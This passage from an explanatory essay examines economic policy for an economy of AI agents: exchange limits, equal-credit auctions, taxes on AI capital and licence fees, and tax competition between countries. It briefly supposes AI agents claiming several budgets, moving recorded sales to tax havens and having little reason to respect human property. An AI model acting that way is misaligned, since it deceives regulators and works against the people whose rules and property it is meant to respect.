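Under all three rules, the workers are fed and the agents get the same 58 plots' worth of computing. But under the exchange limit, agents get that computing for little more than half the price, and human landowners lose the difference. Taxing rent or zoning land for food therefore protects the human share better. Of these two, the tax adjusts more easily if conditions change. If farm yields doubled, a ration would cost 75 and workers could feed themselves, but the zoning rule would still keep 42 plots from being used for computing.

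An exchange limit is also hard to enforce. Tomašev and colleagues point out that no single company or regulator controls how separate the agents' markets are, because that depends on what everyone does. For example, a power company that accepted the agents' currency would let them bid for electricity again.

A second proposal is to give each person's agent the same amount of currency and let the agents bid for computing time, data and priority. It adapts an idea from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, whose "envy test" is met when no one would prefer someone else's bundle to their own. Suppose Ann and Ben each have 100 credits. Ann's agent buys computing time for her research, and Ben's buys quick service for his shop. If neither would swap, the result passes the test.

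Passing the test doesn't make people equally well off. As Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge, a more capable agent may bid better or get more out of the same resources. The auction also leaves out anyone without an agent. If the winners can reinvest, budgets become unequal, so somebody has to issue new equal ones regularly. The issuer would need proof that each account belongs to a different human, since one agent could otherwise claim many budgets. Tomašev and colleagues suggest the law could also forbid trade with unregistered agents.

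A stricter approach is to limit what agents may own. The state laws against AI personhood partly do this, and the Ohio bill would do it outright. But agents could still control property through companies, and they would have less reason to respect human property if they had no similar property of their own to lose.

### Steering technology to protect wages

Steering means changing which technologies people develop. Governments could fund tools that need a skilled human user, or data centres that use land nobody can farm. In 2019, Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz argued for public research funding, so that the public receives the returns, and for shorter patents. *Korinek & Stiglitz — AI, Innovator Rents and Non-Distortionary Redistribution* summarises their argument.

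Slowing machines down would do little for wages. In the land model, a landless worker starves whether a machine does the work of four people or 16. Steering technology would have to keep some human work essential, and companies would have a strong incentive to automate that work next. A wage subsidy has a similar weakness, since the neighbour earns 2,000 and the subsidy would have to be 29 times his pay.

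### Countries that own AI and countries that import it

How well a tax works also depends on where the AI's owners live. Wossnig simulates 2,000 households in a country where AI and robots gradually take over production. If the owners live there, the profits stay in the country but go mostly to people with capital, whom a wealth tax can reach. If the owners live abroad, about 13% of output leaves the country every year as licence fees for the AI models. Companies deduct these fees from their taxable profits, so an ordinary corporate tax doesn't apply to them.

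The foreign owners use the fees to buy local companies. Without new taxes, they end up with about 69% of the importing country's capital:

| Tax in the importing country | Revenue, % of output | Foreign share of capital |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 69% |
| 15% on income from robots | 1.5 | 64% |
| 10% on AI revenue earned in the country | 3.7 | 51% |
| 30% on licence fees, paid out to residents | 4.0 | 40% |

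These ownership figures depend on the assumption that foreigners can spend the fees only on the country's own assets. If they instead take all the fees out as goods, they end up owning nothing there, but the country invests less and its output is roughly a quarter lower. The 30% rate is also higher than most tax treaties allow.

The taxes on AI revenue and licence fees raise the same amount wherever the servers are, but less if the owner can record the income in a tax haven. In Wossnig's simulation of all these taxes together, when the owner can do this easily, tax revenue falls from 7.6% of output to 5.3%, and the owner's share of the country's capital rises from 34% to 48%. Competition from free AI models would also reduce foreign ownership, but it would leave no markup to tax.

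If agents came to own most capital, every country, including the United States, would be in the importer's position, because agents that keep their earnings affect residents' incomes just as foreign owners do. A tax on residents' wealth would miss most of that capital, so governments would have to tax income or assets where they could physically reach them.

### When countries compete

A country that taxes AI capital when others don't may lose it. Suppose investors can earn 8% anywhere, and a small country introduces a 1% yearly levy on AI hardware. Investors will build elsewhere until hardware in that country is scarce enough to earn 9% before the levy. With less hardware in the country, its workers and landowners earn less, so they effectively pay for the levy. Growiec and colleagues conclude that basic income and basic capital would both work better with international coordination.

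An agreement between countries to tax AI capital gives each member a reason to cheat. Suppose ten countries each host AI capital worth 1,000 and charge a 1% levy, so each raises 10 a year. If one secretly cuts its rate to 0.9% and attracts all the capital, it raises 90 a year. When the others find out, everyone cuts their rates until nobody raises anything. If governments value revenue next year at 95% of the same amount this year, the agreement holds only if the others discover the cheating within two years. With just two countries, cheating raises only 18 a year, and the agreement holds even if discovery takes 15 years.

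An agreement is most likely to last if it covers a few patient countries that can inspect one another's data centres. They must also still be able to punish a member when they catch it cheating, which may be the hardest condition to meet. If an economy of agents doubled every 18 months, as in Hanson's model, a country that attracted most of the agents could become too powerful to punish within a few years.

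The global minimum tax shows how such an agreement can work and how it can fail. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum rate of 15% for large multinational companies. If one country charges less, others can collect the difference, so a tax haven gains little by undercutting them. But in June 2025, after Congress considered a retaliatory tax, the other G7 countries agreed to exempt American companies, including many of the largest AI companies, from the main rules.

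A country can avoid some of this competition by taxing sales to its own residents. The United Kingdom has charged 2% on the revenue of large digital companies since 2020, and the tax has caused disputes with the United States. American proposals in 2026 included a 10% surcharge on token charges and a 3% levy on revenue from AI use, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested. Critics of token taxes said that companies could change how they count tokens, and that a tax on American providers would help foreign ones. A tax on sales avoids the second problem if it also applies to foreign providers.

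It works only while agents sell to people. If they trade mostly with one another, they can record those sales in whichever country taxes them least. Their data centres, land and power supply would still be in some country, whose government could tax them as long as it could cut off the electricity.
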